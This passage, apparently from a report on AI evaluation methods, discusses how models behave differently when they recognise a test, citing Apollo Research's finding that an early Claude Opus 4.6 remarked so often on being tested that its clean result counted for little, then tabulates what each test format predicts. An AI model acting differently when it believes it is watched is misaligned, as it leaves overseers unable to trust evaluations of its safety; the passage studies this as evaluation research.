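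There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this recognition has already influenced the results of tests of current models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Apollo Research, an outside company that tests models for deception, found no serious misalignment in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't treat this result as much evidence of safety, according to the model's documentation, as quoted by Ivanov in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

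Replayed conversations lack most of the obvious signs that a model is being tested, which is a strong reason to use them to forecast misbehaviour. These signs matter less when measuring skill, because a model that tries its best in both testing and deployment will get the same score whether or not it recognises the test.

### What each format has been shown to predict

The table compares the evidence that each format's results predict something outside the test. "Sandboxes" covers working copies of software and websites as well as robot simulators.

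| Format | What it has been shown to predict | Models compared | No evidence found that it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static questions | Scores on four agent benchmarks (PACE), but not how well people did with medical assistants | 14 for PACE, 3 for medical assistants | Agents' success in deployment |
| Recorded paths | Success in working phone apps, moderately well | 6 | Success for real phone users |
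| Sandboxes | The order of robot policies on real robots, if the simulator is well matched. Coding tests overstated acceptance by maintainers and gave mixed results for user ratings | 6 to 9 for robots, 5 for acceptance, 3 for ratings | Time saved by developers, or rates of rare misbehaviour |
| Live systems | Nothing beyond the test itself | None | Success for customers, or success after the system changes |
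| Replayed traffic | Rates of misbehaviour in chat, usually within a factor of two to five, and the direction of most large changes | 3, all from OpenAI | Success at tasks, or failures too rare to appear in the sample |
| Field trials | They measure time saved or user ratings directly | 3 for ratings; the trials of time saved did not compare models | Results for other users or newer models |
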